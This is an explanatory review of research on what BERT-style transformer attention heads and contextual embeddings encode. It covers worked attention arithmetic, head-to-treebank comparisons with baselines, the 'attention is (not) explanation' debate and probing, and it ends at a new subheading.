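# Interpreting what transformer attention heads and contextual embeddings encode

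## Attention heads, contextual embeddings and what it means to encode something

A transformer is a neural network that represents each word of a text as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and revises those vectors layer by layer according to the surrounding words. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and it has since become the standard architecture of large language models. Training adjusts the network's parameters until it predicts missing or upcoming words well. Because nobody writes grammar rules into the network, researchers have to find out what information the resulting vectors contain about nouns, subjects or people's names.

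Most of this research studies contextual embeddings and attention heads. A contextual embedding is the vector that a transformer holds for one token (a word or part of a word) at one layer. An attention head is a unit within a layer that computes how much each token draws on every other token and combines their vectors accordingly. Researchers compare heads with annotated grammar, train classifiers on the vectors, match a word to similar contexts in a labelled collection of text, or disable a head and measure what the model does worse without it. Their findings often take the form "this head encodes direct objects" or "this layer encodes parts of speech". Such a finding rests on a particular collection of text and often on one trained copy of one model, so it may not hold elsewhere. What it shows also depends on what "encodes" means.

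### One sentence through one layer

The first step in processing the sentence "Maria lost her watch" is to split it into tokens. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a model of that name with a vocabulary of about 30,000 word pieces. Common words like these four normally become one token each, while rarer words are split into several pieces. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) studied BERT's attention on data in which about 8% of the words were split. BERT also adds a special token at the start of the text and a separator at the end, which the arithmetic below leaves out.

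Each token starts with a learned vector for the word piece, plus one for its position. At this stage, "watch" has the same word vector whether it means a timepiece or the act of looking. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use two sentences to show why a fixed vector is inadequate: "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" and "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too wide." "It" means the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second, and only a vector that depends on the surrounding text can reflect the difference.

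Attention heads supply that dependence. Each head has three learned matrices, which turn the vector of token i into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The query stands for the token in its role of drawing on others, the key for the token as something to draw on, and the value is the material that the head then mixes. The head computes

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √dₖ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ / √dₖ)

oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

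The dot product qᵢ·kⱼ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and dₖ is the number of entries in a query or key. The softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The weight αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j, and oᵢ is the head output for token i.

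Suppose a head gives "her" the query (2, 0, 1, 1). The invented keys have four entries each, so the divisor √dₖ is 2, and the row of weights for "her" is as follows.

| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | (2, 1, 1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.644 |
| lost | (0, 2, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.087 |
| her | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.032 |
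| watch | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.237 |

If the value vectors are (1, 0) for "Maria", (0, 1) for "lost", (1, 1) for "her" and (0, 2) for "watch", the head's output for "her" is (0.676, 0.593). The head repeats this calculation for the other three tokens, and the four rows of attention weights form its attention pattern, here a 4 × 4 matrix.

Without the divisor, the weight on "Maria" would rise from 0.644 to 0.865. Vaswani and colleagues added it because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and they suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where training hardly changes the weights. Some later papers, including Clark and colleagues' paper and *EXBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2020), leave the divisor out when they write the formula.

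A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. BERT-base has 12 heads per layer. Each head outputs 64 numbers per token, and the layer joins these outputs into a vector of 768 numbers. It multiplies this vector by another learned matrix and adds the result to the vector that entered the layer for that token. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately, and the layer adds its output too, with some rescaling along the way. The result is the token's contextual embedding at this layer and the input to the next. With 12 layers, the model has 144 heads, which researchers label by layer and head number, so 8-10 is head 10 of layer 8. Some papers count from 0 and others from 1, so the same label can mean different heads.

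Clark and colleagues consider attention naturally interpretable because a weight is how much a word counts in computing the current word's next vector. This is correct for one head in one layer, but the weights are easy to overinterpret. From the second layer on, the vector at the position of "Maria" already contains information from the other words, so a weight of 0.644 on that position does not apply to the name alone. A word's contribution to the head output also depends on the length of its value vector. In the example, "watch" receives 37% as much weight as "Maria", but its contribution is 74% as long because its value vector is twice as long. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) report in *A Primer in BERTology*, a survey of more than 150 studies of BERT, that researchers dispute how far attention weights explain a model. They add that the patterns of individual heads do not give the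 full picture, because non-linear steps follow attention.

### Models that see both sides and models that see only the left

In the table, "her" draws on "watch", a word that comes after it. BERT can use later words because of how it was trained. A model that predicts the next word can't have access to the words on the right, or the task would be trivial. Devlin and colleagues instead picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained BERT to recover them from the context on both sides. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and left 10% unchanged. They didn't mask every chosen token because the mask token never appears when the model is later used on a task. Given "Maria lost her" followed by a mask token, a masked model like BERT computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Devlin and colleagues also trained BERT to predict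 whether one passage actually follows another.

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is autoregressive, meaning it predicts each token from the ones before it. To prevent it from reading ahead, each head sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weight exactly zero. This step is also called masking, though it hides positions from a head and leaves the input text intact. With the same numbers as before, the weight on "watch" in the row for "her" becomes zero, the weights on "Maria", "lost" and "her" become 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the head output changes to (0.886, 0.156). Across the four rows, six of the sixteen weights are now zero, all above the diagonal, so the matrix is triangular. Jurafsky and Martin's 2026 draft of *Speech and Language Processing* describes autoregressive models as the most common language models, but much of the early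 work on interpreting attention heads concerned BERT.

This difference limits which findings carry over. In an autoregressive model, "watch" can attend to the earlier word "lost" but not the reverse, so no head can link a verb forward to its object. Hoover and colleagues ran into this with GPT-2, where a preposition cannot attend to the noun that follows it. The limit also affects embeddings. After "the chicken didn't cross the road because it", an autoregressive model has no evidence yet about which noun "it" refers to, and its vector for "it" stays the same whatever comes next. Any attempt to read the referent from that vector will do badly because it uses the wrong position.

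### Labels and distances

To find out how a vector or head relates to grammar, researchers need an annotated corpus, which is text with its grammar already marked. Such a corpus could label the example like this.

| Word | Part of speech | Dependency relation | Governing word | Named entity | Coreference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | proper noun | subject | lost | person | same as "her" |
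| lost | verb | root of the sentence | none | none | none |
| her | pronoun | possessive | watch | none | same as "Maria" |
| watch | noun | direct object | lost | none | none |

Part of speech is a property of a single word. A dependency relation is a labelled link from a word to the one that governs it, and every word except the root has exactly one governing word. Linguists call the governing word the "head" of the relation. This use of "head" is unrelated to attention heads. Papers abbreviate the relations, for example *nsubj* for a subject, *obj* or *dobj* for a direct object, and *det* for a determiner such as "the". A named entity is a name with a type, such as person or place. Coreference connects expressions that stand for the same thing. Identifying it here takes some judgement, because the sentence alone does not rule out that Maria lost another woman's watch.

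Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their chapter on dependency parsing, describe how annotators build such corpora by hand, by correcting a program's output, or by converting older collections with fixed rules. The largest open project, Universal Dependencies, has 37 relations and covers more than 100 languages. Its labels are still conventions. In "through Denver", for example, Universal Dependencies makes the noun govern the preposition, while the rules for the Penn Treebank, a widely used corpus of English, do the reverse. An attention pattern that matches one corpus could therefore fail to match the other.

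Other methods start from the vectors and need a measure of how alike two of them are. The usual choice is cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

The cosine of two vectors equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Because it divides by the vectors' lengths, doubling a vector does not change the cosine. The two head outputs for "her" computed above, (0.676, 0.593) with the whole sentence and (0.886, 0.156) with only the words up to "her", have a cosine of about 0.85. A vector's nearest neighbours are the stored vectors with which it has the highest cosine.

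Whether a cosine of 0.85 is high depends on the model. Rogers and colleagues cite measurements by Kawin Ethayarajh showing that BERT's embeddings crowd into a narrow cone, more so in later layers, so even two random words have a much higher cosine than they would if the vectors were spread evenly in all directions. The cosine between two words is therefore informative only when compared with the cosines of other pairs from the same layer.

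### Three claims behind the word "encodes"

On the weakest reading, the claim that BERT encodes the fact that "watch" is a direct object means that something about the vector or the head correlates with the label across many sentences. For example, the strongest attention weight from an object might usually fall on its verb, or the nearest neighbours of an object's vector might mostly be objects too. Comparing heads with an annotated corpus tests this reading, as does counting the labels of neighbours. But a head can match the labels without any link to grammar. In the example, the verb stands two words before its object, as it often does in English, so a head that always attended two words back would pick out the verb for many objects.

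A stronger reading of "encode" is that the label is decodable from the vector. Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the label from the vector and then tested on words it was not trained on. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the vector, though the reason may be simple. A probe that had only memorised a label for each word would get "her" right, because "her" is almost always a pronoun, but it would sometimes get "watch" wrong, because "watch" can be a noun or a verb. A probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is missing, since a different probe might have succeeded.

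In the strongest sense, encoding information means that the model uses it to make predictions. Testing this requires an intervention, in which researchers remove or replace a head's output or part of a vector and measure how the predictions change. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Yanai Elazar and colleagues combined this with probing. They used a linear probe to find the directions in the vectors from which a feature could be read, then removed those directions and measured the change in performance. Rogers and colleagues report that, by this test, BERT's word prediction relies on part of speech.

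That need not happen with every label a probe can read. Probes recover named entities from BERT's vectors with high scores, but in one study that Rogers and colleagues cite, swapping the names in a coreference task changed 85% of the predictions. If BERT had relied on a general notion of "person", replacing Maria with another name should have made little difference. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examines how four models represent the relation between a concept and the broader one it falls under. Linear readouts recovered this relation with an accuracy of roughly 0.5 to 0.9 in all four. The score for causal influence on the predicted words lay between 0.35 and 0.7 in most settings, but it was often low in Qwen3 14B, even where the accuracy was reasonable. A finding about whether one model uses the information is therefore weak evidence about another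 model, even when probes give similar results on both.

Decodable information can also make up very little of a vector. Probes predict features from a model's vectors, but *Beyond Decodability* (2026) did the reverse and reconstructed the vectors from known features. It found that in a speech model tuned to identify speakers, a probe could still read speech sounds from the top layers with non-trivial accuracy, though those sounds contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction. A probe's accuracy therefore reveals little about what a vector mostly contains. The model may still use the speech sounds, because a small part of a vector can affect the output.

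In transformers that count the objects in an image, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that a probe can miss information the model uses and recover information it doesn't use. The experiments replaced the vectors of single tokens, each representing a piece of the image, and checked whether the predicted count changed. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the tokens that showed objects, but replacing those tokens no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing them changed predictions even though probes recovered little about the count. Replacement identifies the tokens that matter, but it doesn't show whether they carry the count itself or only an intermediate signal from which later layers work it out.

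## Comparing BERT's attention heads with annotated grammar

Attention heads and dependency annotations both link words, so the most direct way to look for grammar in a head is to compare its links with the annotated ones. Clark and colleagues did this in 2019 for all 144 heads of BERT-base. By their account, earlier studies had either displayed BERT's attention patterns without measuring them or given each head of a translation model a single score for grammar as a whole. They scored each head on each relation separately and found that some heads closely match particular relations. Other researchers soon repeated the comparison on larger models and in other languages. Also in 2019, a dispute began over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, which affects how much researchers can conclude from these matches.

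### Scoring a head as an untrained classifier

Clark and colleagues ran BERT on the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, annotated with the Stanford Dependencies scheme. The annotations link whole words, but BERT computes attention between word pieces, so they first converted its weights to attention between words. They summed the weights to the pieces of a split word and averaged the weights from them. For example, suppose BERT splits the last word of "Maria lost her wristwatch" into "wrist" and "watch". If the weights from "lost" to these pieces are 0.35 and 0.25, the weight from "lost" to "wristwatch" is 0.60. If the weights from "wrist" and "watch" to "lost" are 0.6 and 0.4, the weight from "wristwatch" to "lost" is 0.5. After the conversion, the weights from each word still add up to 1.

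The head's prediction for a word is whichever other word receives the most weight from it. Nothing is trained at this step, because the attention pattern itself supplies the answer. Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, write the resulting accuracy as

accuracy = |{(i, j) ∈ E : j = argmax A[i]}| / |E|

where E is the set of word pairs that the treebank links by one relation, A[i] is the row of weights for word i, and argmax picks the word with the largest weight in that row. The pairs can run from the dependent to its governing word or the other way round. Clark and colleagues tried both directions. For every relation they list except the object of a preposition, the better match came from the dependent attending to its governing word. They think this is because each dependent has only one governing word, while a governing word can have several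 dependents.

This score discards most of the attention pattern. It counts the word that receives the most attention as the prediction, even if that word receives only 6%. Some heads in the lower layers spread their attention so widely that no word gets more than about 10%. The score also ignores BERT's special tokens, which often receive most of the attention, though Clark and colleagues report that this makes little difference to the accuracy of most heads.

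### Why the baseline changes the reading

Nine of BERT's heads put more than half of their attention on the previous or the next token, and in English such a head can match many relations through word order alone. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with a fixed-offset baseline, which always picks the word at a set distance from the dependent. They used the distance that worked best for each relation. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows the net share of the baseline's errors that the head removes.

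| Relation | Example (dependent in italics) | Best head | Accuracy | Baseline and offset | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | *the* watch | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% (next word) | 88% |
| Direct object | lost her *watch* | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% (two words back) | 78% |
| Passive auxiliary | *was* lost | 4-10 | 82.5% | 40.5% (next word) | 71% |
| Possessive | *her* watch | 7-6 | 80.5% | 47.7% (next word) | 63% |
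| Subject | *Maria* lost | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% (next word) | 24% |
| Adjective | *old* watch | 4-10 | 75.6% | 68.3% (next word) | 23% |
| Noun compound | *pocket* watch | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% (next word) | 1% |
| Verb particle | gave *up* | 6-7 | 99.1% | 91.4% (previous word) | 90% |

Head 4-10 scores 70.4% on noun compounds, higher than the 58.5% for subjects, but always choosing the next word gets 70.2% of compounds right, so the head's score is no evidence of grammar. The same head is also the best one for passive auxiliaries, where it scores 82.5% and the next-word rule only 40.5%, so it can't simply be attending to the next word.

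The baseline rules out only one kind of shortcut, choosing a word at a fixed distance. A rule such as "choose the nearest verb to the left" also needs no parse of the sentence, and it should match more objects to their verbs than any fixed distance would. Clark and colleagues did not test single heads against such rules. Their result for direct objects therefore shows that head 8-10 responds to more than distance, but not whether it follows the grammatical relation or a cruder combination of word class and order.

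No single head handles grammar in general. The usual measure is the unlabelled attachment score (UAS), the percentage of words for which a method finds the right governing word, whatever the relation. The best head scores 34.5, compared with 26.3 for always choosing the next word. Some of the mismatch between heads and the treebank comes from how the treebank is annotated. In possessives with "'s", for example, head 7-6 links the "'s" to the possessed noun, while the treebank links the possessor to that noun. The 80.5% in the table counts the head's choice as correct.

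Clark and colleagues also tested coreference, on a separate corpus, CoNLL-2012. For each expression that refers back to something, they checked whether its main word attended most to the main word of an earlier expression for the same thing. Head 5-4 did so in 65% of cases. Choosing the nearest earlier expression was right 27% of the time, and choosing the nearest one with the same main word was right 52% of the time. A simple system of hand-written rules did better than the head, at 69%. It looks for identical wording, then for the same main word, then for agreement in number, gender and person. The head still did much better than word matching, and Clark and colleagues suggest that it can match synonyms.

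### Combining all the heads

If different heads specialise in different relations, a combination of them should recover more of the sentence than any one head. To measure this, Clark and colleagues trained a probe on the attention weights, leaving BERT itself unchanged:

p(i | j) ∝ exp( Σₖ (wₖ αᵏᵢⱼ + uₖ αᵏⱼᵢ) )

Here p(i | j) is the probability that word i governs word j, and αᵏᵢⱼ is the attention weight from i to j in head k. The sum runs over all 144 heads. The sign ∝ means the probe divides each result by the total for all candidate words, as in a softmax. Training sets two numbers per head, wₖ and uₖ, one for each direction of attention, for a total of 288. The probe reached a UAS of 61.

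This version gives a head the same importance for every pair of words, although 8-11 is useful mainly for determiners. A second version lets the importance depend on the two words:

p(i | j) ∝ exp( Σₖ (Wₖ(vᵢ ⊕ vⱼ) αᵏᵢⱼ + Uₖ(vᵢ ⊕ vⱼ) αᵏⱼᵢ) )

The vectors vᵢ and vⱼ are GloVe embeddings, which are the same for a word in every context, and ⊕ joins them end to end. The probe can learn to rely on head 8-11 for "the" and "cat". This version reached 77.

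Part of that score comes from the words. A small network given the GloVe vectors and the distance between the words, but nothing from BERT, scored 58, only three points below the probe that used attention alone. The attention patterns therefore add the most when the probe also has information about the words they connect. When Clark and colleagues gave the second probe attention patterns from a BERT with random weights except for its word and position embeddings, the score fell to 30, so the probe is unlikely to have learned to parse from the word vectors alone. The 77 shows that much of English dependency structure can be decoded from BERT's attention. Unlike the match between head 8-10 and direct objects, this result depends on a probe that learned from labelled sentences how to combine the heads.

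### Other models, treebanks and languages

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, applied almost the same scoring to BERT-large and to RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was trained longer on more text. Each model has 24 layers of 16 heads. The study used an English treebank from Universal Dependencies and accepted a link in either direction. In the version of BERT-large that ignores capital letters, the best head for direct objects scored 86.4%, almost the same as in BERT-base, compared with 40.5% for the best fixed offset and 12.9% for a BERT with random weights. The best object head scored lower in the version that distinguishes capitals (77.4%) and in RoBERTa (69.3%). For adjectives and adverbs, the best heads in BERT-large were only about five points above the baseline.

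Htut and colleagues also looked for a head that could parse whole sentences. An algorithm started from the root given in the treebank and chose the tree whose links had the greatest total attention weight. The resulting trees were only slightly better than linking every word to its neighbour, even though the neighbour rule was not given the root. RoBERTa did worse than the BERT models on individual links for most relations, but it did best when the same four common relations were read from the trees. The ranking of the models therefore depends on how researchers turn attention weights into links.

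Further training on other tasks changed little overall, but after training on whether one sentence follows logically from another, BERT-large's accuracy on clauses that serve as subjects rose from 48.1% to 63.0%. Htut and colleagues interpret this gain, and a similar one for adverbial clauses, as a sign that the task encourages longer links. However, all the percentages they report for clausal subjects are multiples of 1/27, so there were probably only 27 such clauses in the test, of which the model got four more right.

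The head that best matches a relation may cover only part of it. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that in BERT-base, head 3-9 links adjectives to nouns up to two words away, while 7-10 covers longer distances, as between "stable" and "economy" in "a stable, green economy". For direct objects, 7-9 covers short distances and 3-8 covers longer ones. If these labels count from 0 and those of Clark and colleagues count from 1, then 3-9 and 7-9 are the heads listed in the table above as 4-10 for adjectives and 8-10 for objects, and the "direct-object head" would be the one for nearby objects.

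Limisiewicz and colleagues averaged the attention patterns of up to four heads per relation. This raised accuracy from 62.7% to 76.0% for finding the subject from the verb, and from 84.9% to 89.3% for direct objects. They chose the heads on one set of sentences and tested them on another, so selecting from 144 heads did not inflate the scores. Even single heads beat the positional baseline for every relation in at least one direction. For compounds, a single head scored 83.2% against the baseline's 75.8%, whereas Clark and colleagues had found no advantage with their text and annotation.

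Conversely, one head sometimes serves several relations. Some heads link adjectives, determiners and auxiliaries alike to the main word of their phrase, so a label such as "adjective head" would be too narrow.

Before scoring, Limisiewicz and colleagues changed the treebank in three ways to match what they had seen in BERT. For example, Universal Dependencies makes "animal" the root of "cat is an animal", but they made "is" the root. The changes raised accuracy for subjects from 70.1% to 76.0%, but they raised the positional baseline more, from 24.6% to 45.8%. The better fit to the new labels is therefore weak evidence that BERT has a grammar of its own.

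The method worked less well in some other languages. Limisiewicz and colleagues applied it to a multilingual BERT in nine languages and compared the heads' average accuracy on relations within clauses with that of the positional baseline. The heads scored 73.2% against 52.8% in English and 77.0% against 55.6% in Finnish. Their advantage was smaller in Turkish, at 68.0% against 60.0%, and in Korean they did worse than the baseline, at 32.4% against 41.8%. Turkish, Korean and Japanese all put the verb last, yet in Japanese the heads beat the baseline by 12.6 points. The researchers suspect that the model was trained on less text in the languages where the method worked less well. Hoover and colleagues' tool exBERT reproduced some of the English findings.

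### Attention to the separator

Much of BERT's attention goes to tokens with no grammatical role. Clark and colleagues ran the model on about 1,000 Wikipedia passages, most of them 128 tokens long. Each passage contained two separator tokens, written [SEP], which would receive about 1/64 of the total attention if it were spread evenly. In layers 6 to 10, they received more than half.

Clark and colleagues suggest that attention to the separator works as a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing. Each word's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head has to put them somewhere even when the relation it tracks is absent. In head 8-10, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator.

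In the middle layers, more than 90% of the separator's attention goes to itself and to the other separator. This is evidence against the explanation that the separator gathers information about the whole passage for other heads to use, because it would then be expected to attend widely. Clark and colleagues also calculated how strongly BERT's error in predicting masked words responds to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where attention to the separator becomes high, small changes in that attention have almost no effect on the error.

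This leaves open how a large weight can do so little. The answer found by Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, lies in the value vectors. They write what a head adds for token i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), with f(x) = (x Wⱽ + bⱽ) Wᴼ

where f turns a token's vector into its value vector and then applies the head's part of the matrix that joins the heads. The contribution of token j is the vector αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), and they propose its length, ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, as a better measure than the weight αᵢⱼ. On the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used, separators received large weights but had short vectors, so they contributed little. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Common words in general had shorter vectors than rare ones, although they did not receive less attention.

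These results fit the no-op account, but Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, return to the idea of a store and conclude that BERT keeps general context in the separator. They traced the outputs of heads back to the original words and found that heads which attend mostly to special tokens draw on words from across the passage. The two findings are compatible because Pascual and colleagues divided each word's contribution by the total, which shows where a head's output comes from but not how large it is. A head could draw on the whole passage and still add very little to a token.

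### Whether attention explains predictions

The separator shows that a high weight need not mean a large influence. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, had already argued more broadly against reading weights as explanations. Researchers often presented the words with the highest weights as the reason for a model's prediction. Jain and Wallace argued that if the weights are a faithful explanation, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

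Jain and Wallace tested this on non-transformer models that classify texts, answer questions and compare sentences. In the main version, a recurrent network read the text word by word in both directions, and a single attention layer then combined the results. For film reviews, the ranking of words by attention had a correlation of only 0.37 with their ranking by gradient, which measures how much a small change to a word affects the prediction. When a simpler network processed each word separately, the correlation rose to about 0.65. They suspect that the recurrent network causes the low correlation, because the vector at each position already contains information from other words.

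Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of trained models and kept everything else fixed. In one negative review, the highest weight was on "waste", in the phrase "what a waste of time". An algorithm searched for weights that were as different as possible but left the prediction almost unchanged. It found a set concentrated on "was", and the model still gave the review a score of 0.01, meaning negative. Jain and Wallace found such alternatives for many texts. One exception was a model that detected diabetes in hospital notes, where moving attention away from a few decisive words did change the prediction.

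Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. A model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, so no working model had produced the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also questioned some of the datasets. When they forced the model to give all words equal weight, its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) for sorting news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They argued that a task that hardly needs attention can't show whether attention explains anything.

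They also retrained the same model with eight different seeds to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights were stable for short film reviews but differed a good deal between seeds for hospital notes without a diabetes diagnosis. This makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for these notes less surprising.

For a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. On long film reviews, one such model had very different weights but scored 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. They then gave each model's weights to a simple network that processes each word in isolation. This network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the second model's weights. The original weights therefore carry information about which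 words matter, even though the model could have made the same predictions with different ones. One of the four datasets, on types of anaemia, showed no such difference.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the same prediction, so attention weights that can favor either word without changing the prediction do not explain it. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one. They distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its output. They acknowledge that their own imitator models show attention weights can fail as the single faithful explanation.

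Clark and colleagues answered that they wanted to know what BERT had learned, and that a head that matches a grammatical relation is of interest even if BERT does not always use it for a task. That is a fair defence of the comparison with the treebank, but the comparison establishes only a correlation. It does not show that BERT relies on head 8-10 when it processes an object. The original experiments may also not carry over to transformers. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a paper on explanation methods, points out that most of the evidence came from text classification, where even random weights do little harm, while translation models get much worse with equal weights.

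### Mixed tokens and interchangeable weights

Transformers have versions of both problems that Jain and Wallace raised. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that for long inputs, many different sets of attention weights give exactly the same head output. The four-word sentence from the previous section shows why.

| Token | Value vector | Original weight | Alternative weight |
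|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | (1, 0) | 0.644 | 0.444 |
| lost | (0, 1) | 0.087 | 0.287 |
| her | (1, 1) | 0.032 | 0.232 |
| watch | (0, 2) | 0.237 | 0.037 |

Both columns of weights add up to 1 and produce the output (0.676, 0.593), yet "watch" has the second-highest weight in one and the lowest in the other. This is possible because the four weights have to meet only three conditions, which are the two numbers in the output and the total of 1. A head in BERT-base outputs 64 numbers, so different weights can always produce the same output once an input has more than 65 tokens. Most newspaper sentences are shorter, so this matters less for the treebank results than for the 128-token passages from Wikipedia.

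Brunner and colleagues also describe how to remove the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output. The remaining part, which they call effective attention, no longer peaks at the separator in the middle layers. This result supports the no-op account through a different method.

The proof concerns what happens after a head has computed its weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that a head must also be able to produce the alternative weights from its queries and keys, and that the size of the key vectors limits which ones it can produce. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, go further and argue that the formal case against attention weights is incorrect. They isolate the components of the attention matrices that have an effect and report that, on context-dependent tasks, these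 components are necessary and sufficient for predicting the model's output. Because their defence covers a processed form of attention, it does not support reading off the largest raw weight.

Mixing is harder to avoid, because every transformer layer combines information from different words. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much of each contextual embedding comes from the word at its own position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer of BERT-base, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another word contributed more than the original one at 30% of positions. They could still identify the original word for 93% of last-layer embeddings by applying a linear transformation and then finding the nearest neighbour within the sentence.

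Pascual and colleagues compared heads' attention weights with what influenced their output. The weights agreed closely with how much each vector entering a head affected its output, with a correlation above 0.85 for 90% of heads. They agreed much less with the influence of the original words, and in the last four layers the median correlation was below 0.25. The attention pattern of head 8-10, which is in the second half of the network, is good evidence that it connects the position of an object with the position of its verb, but it does not show that the head passes on the verb itself.

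Measures that include the value vectors improve on raw weights, though not always by much. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) tested several of them on sentences such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", with "do" masked. Only "pictures" determines whether "do" or "does" is correct, and BERT chose correctly in 96% of such sentences, so it must have used that word. Raw attention from the masked position highlighted the decisive word less than random scores did. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure did clearly better. These scores cover whole layers, so a single specialised head could still have attended to the right word.

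*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* introduces value zeroing, which sets one token's value vector to zero in every head of a layer without changing the attention weights. It then measures how far the other tokens' embeddings move, so it also accounts for the feed-forward network. The paper compared this and other measures with the effect of blanking out each word of the input. The rank correlation was −0.10 for raw attention, 0.19 for the measure based on vector length and 0.26 for value zeroing. Even the best of these is a weak guide to which words the prediction depends on. Including more of the layer did not reliably help, since a version of the length measure that also covered the rescaling and the addition of the old vector scored −0.08.

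### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers still present attention weights as explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case, and presents the model's attention to the sentences of the case as a useful explanation. It cites Wiegreffe and Pinter, whose argument allows this if the explanation only needs to be plausible, but a lawyer who wanted to know what the prediction depended on would need a faithful one.

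Others use attention without relying on that interpretation. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) uses attention to detect unsupported passages in generated text, and compares raw weights with weights adjusted for vector length using Kobayashi and colleagues' method. Researchers can judge such a detector by its accuracy, whether or not the weights explain the generated text.

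In *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025) study the output of BERT-base's heads because they consider attention weights insufficient. They multiplied the output vectors of each pair of tokens to see which ones a head makes similar. In the last layer, most heads did this mainly for nearby tokens, while one connected repetitions of the same word across the whole text. They also found that attention in the final layers concentrates on full stops and commas, and suggest using this to divide texts into segments. Clark and colleagues observed the same concentration in 2019. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors for punctuation are short, which suggests that these tokens mark a boundary but contribute little.

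Researchers do not agree on whether the dispute is over. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) calls it unresolved and therefore treats attention with caution. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) also describes the question as contested, and notes that the early evidence came largely from classifiers. Its experiments shift 16–24% of the attention in autoregressive models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2, and check whether the model's behaviour changes in the direction the weights would predict.

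By contrast, Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, regard the matter as largely resolved. In their view, attention patterns are a good source of hypotheses about what a head does, but only an intervention can confirm them. Studies that removed heads support this caution, since many heads were dispensable and those with the highest weights were not always the most important. By this standard, the match between head 8-10 and direct objects is a reason to test whether disabling the head makes BERT worse at something that depends on objects.

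## Training classifiers to read grammar from contextual embeddings

Attention weights show where a head draws its information from, but the information ends up in the contextual embeddings. Researchers look for grammar there by training classifiers, called probes, on the embeddings while leaving the model unchanged. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax in language models, covers 147 studies that use this method. Part of speech is the simple case because each label belongs to one word, so the probe needs only that word's vector. A parse tree belongs to the whole sentence, so a probe has to find it in the relations between vectors. Hewitt and Manning proposed a way to do this in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019). Critics object that a probe may learn grammar from its own training labels, and that the model may never use what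 the probe finds.

### From distances to a tree

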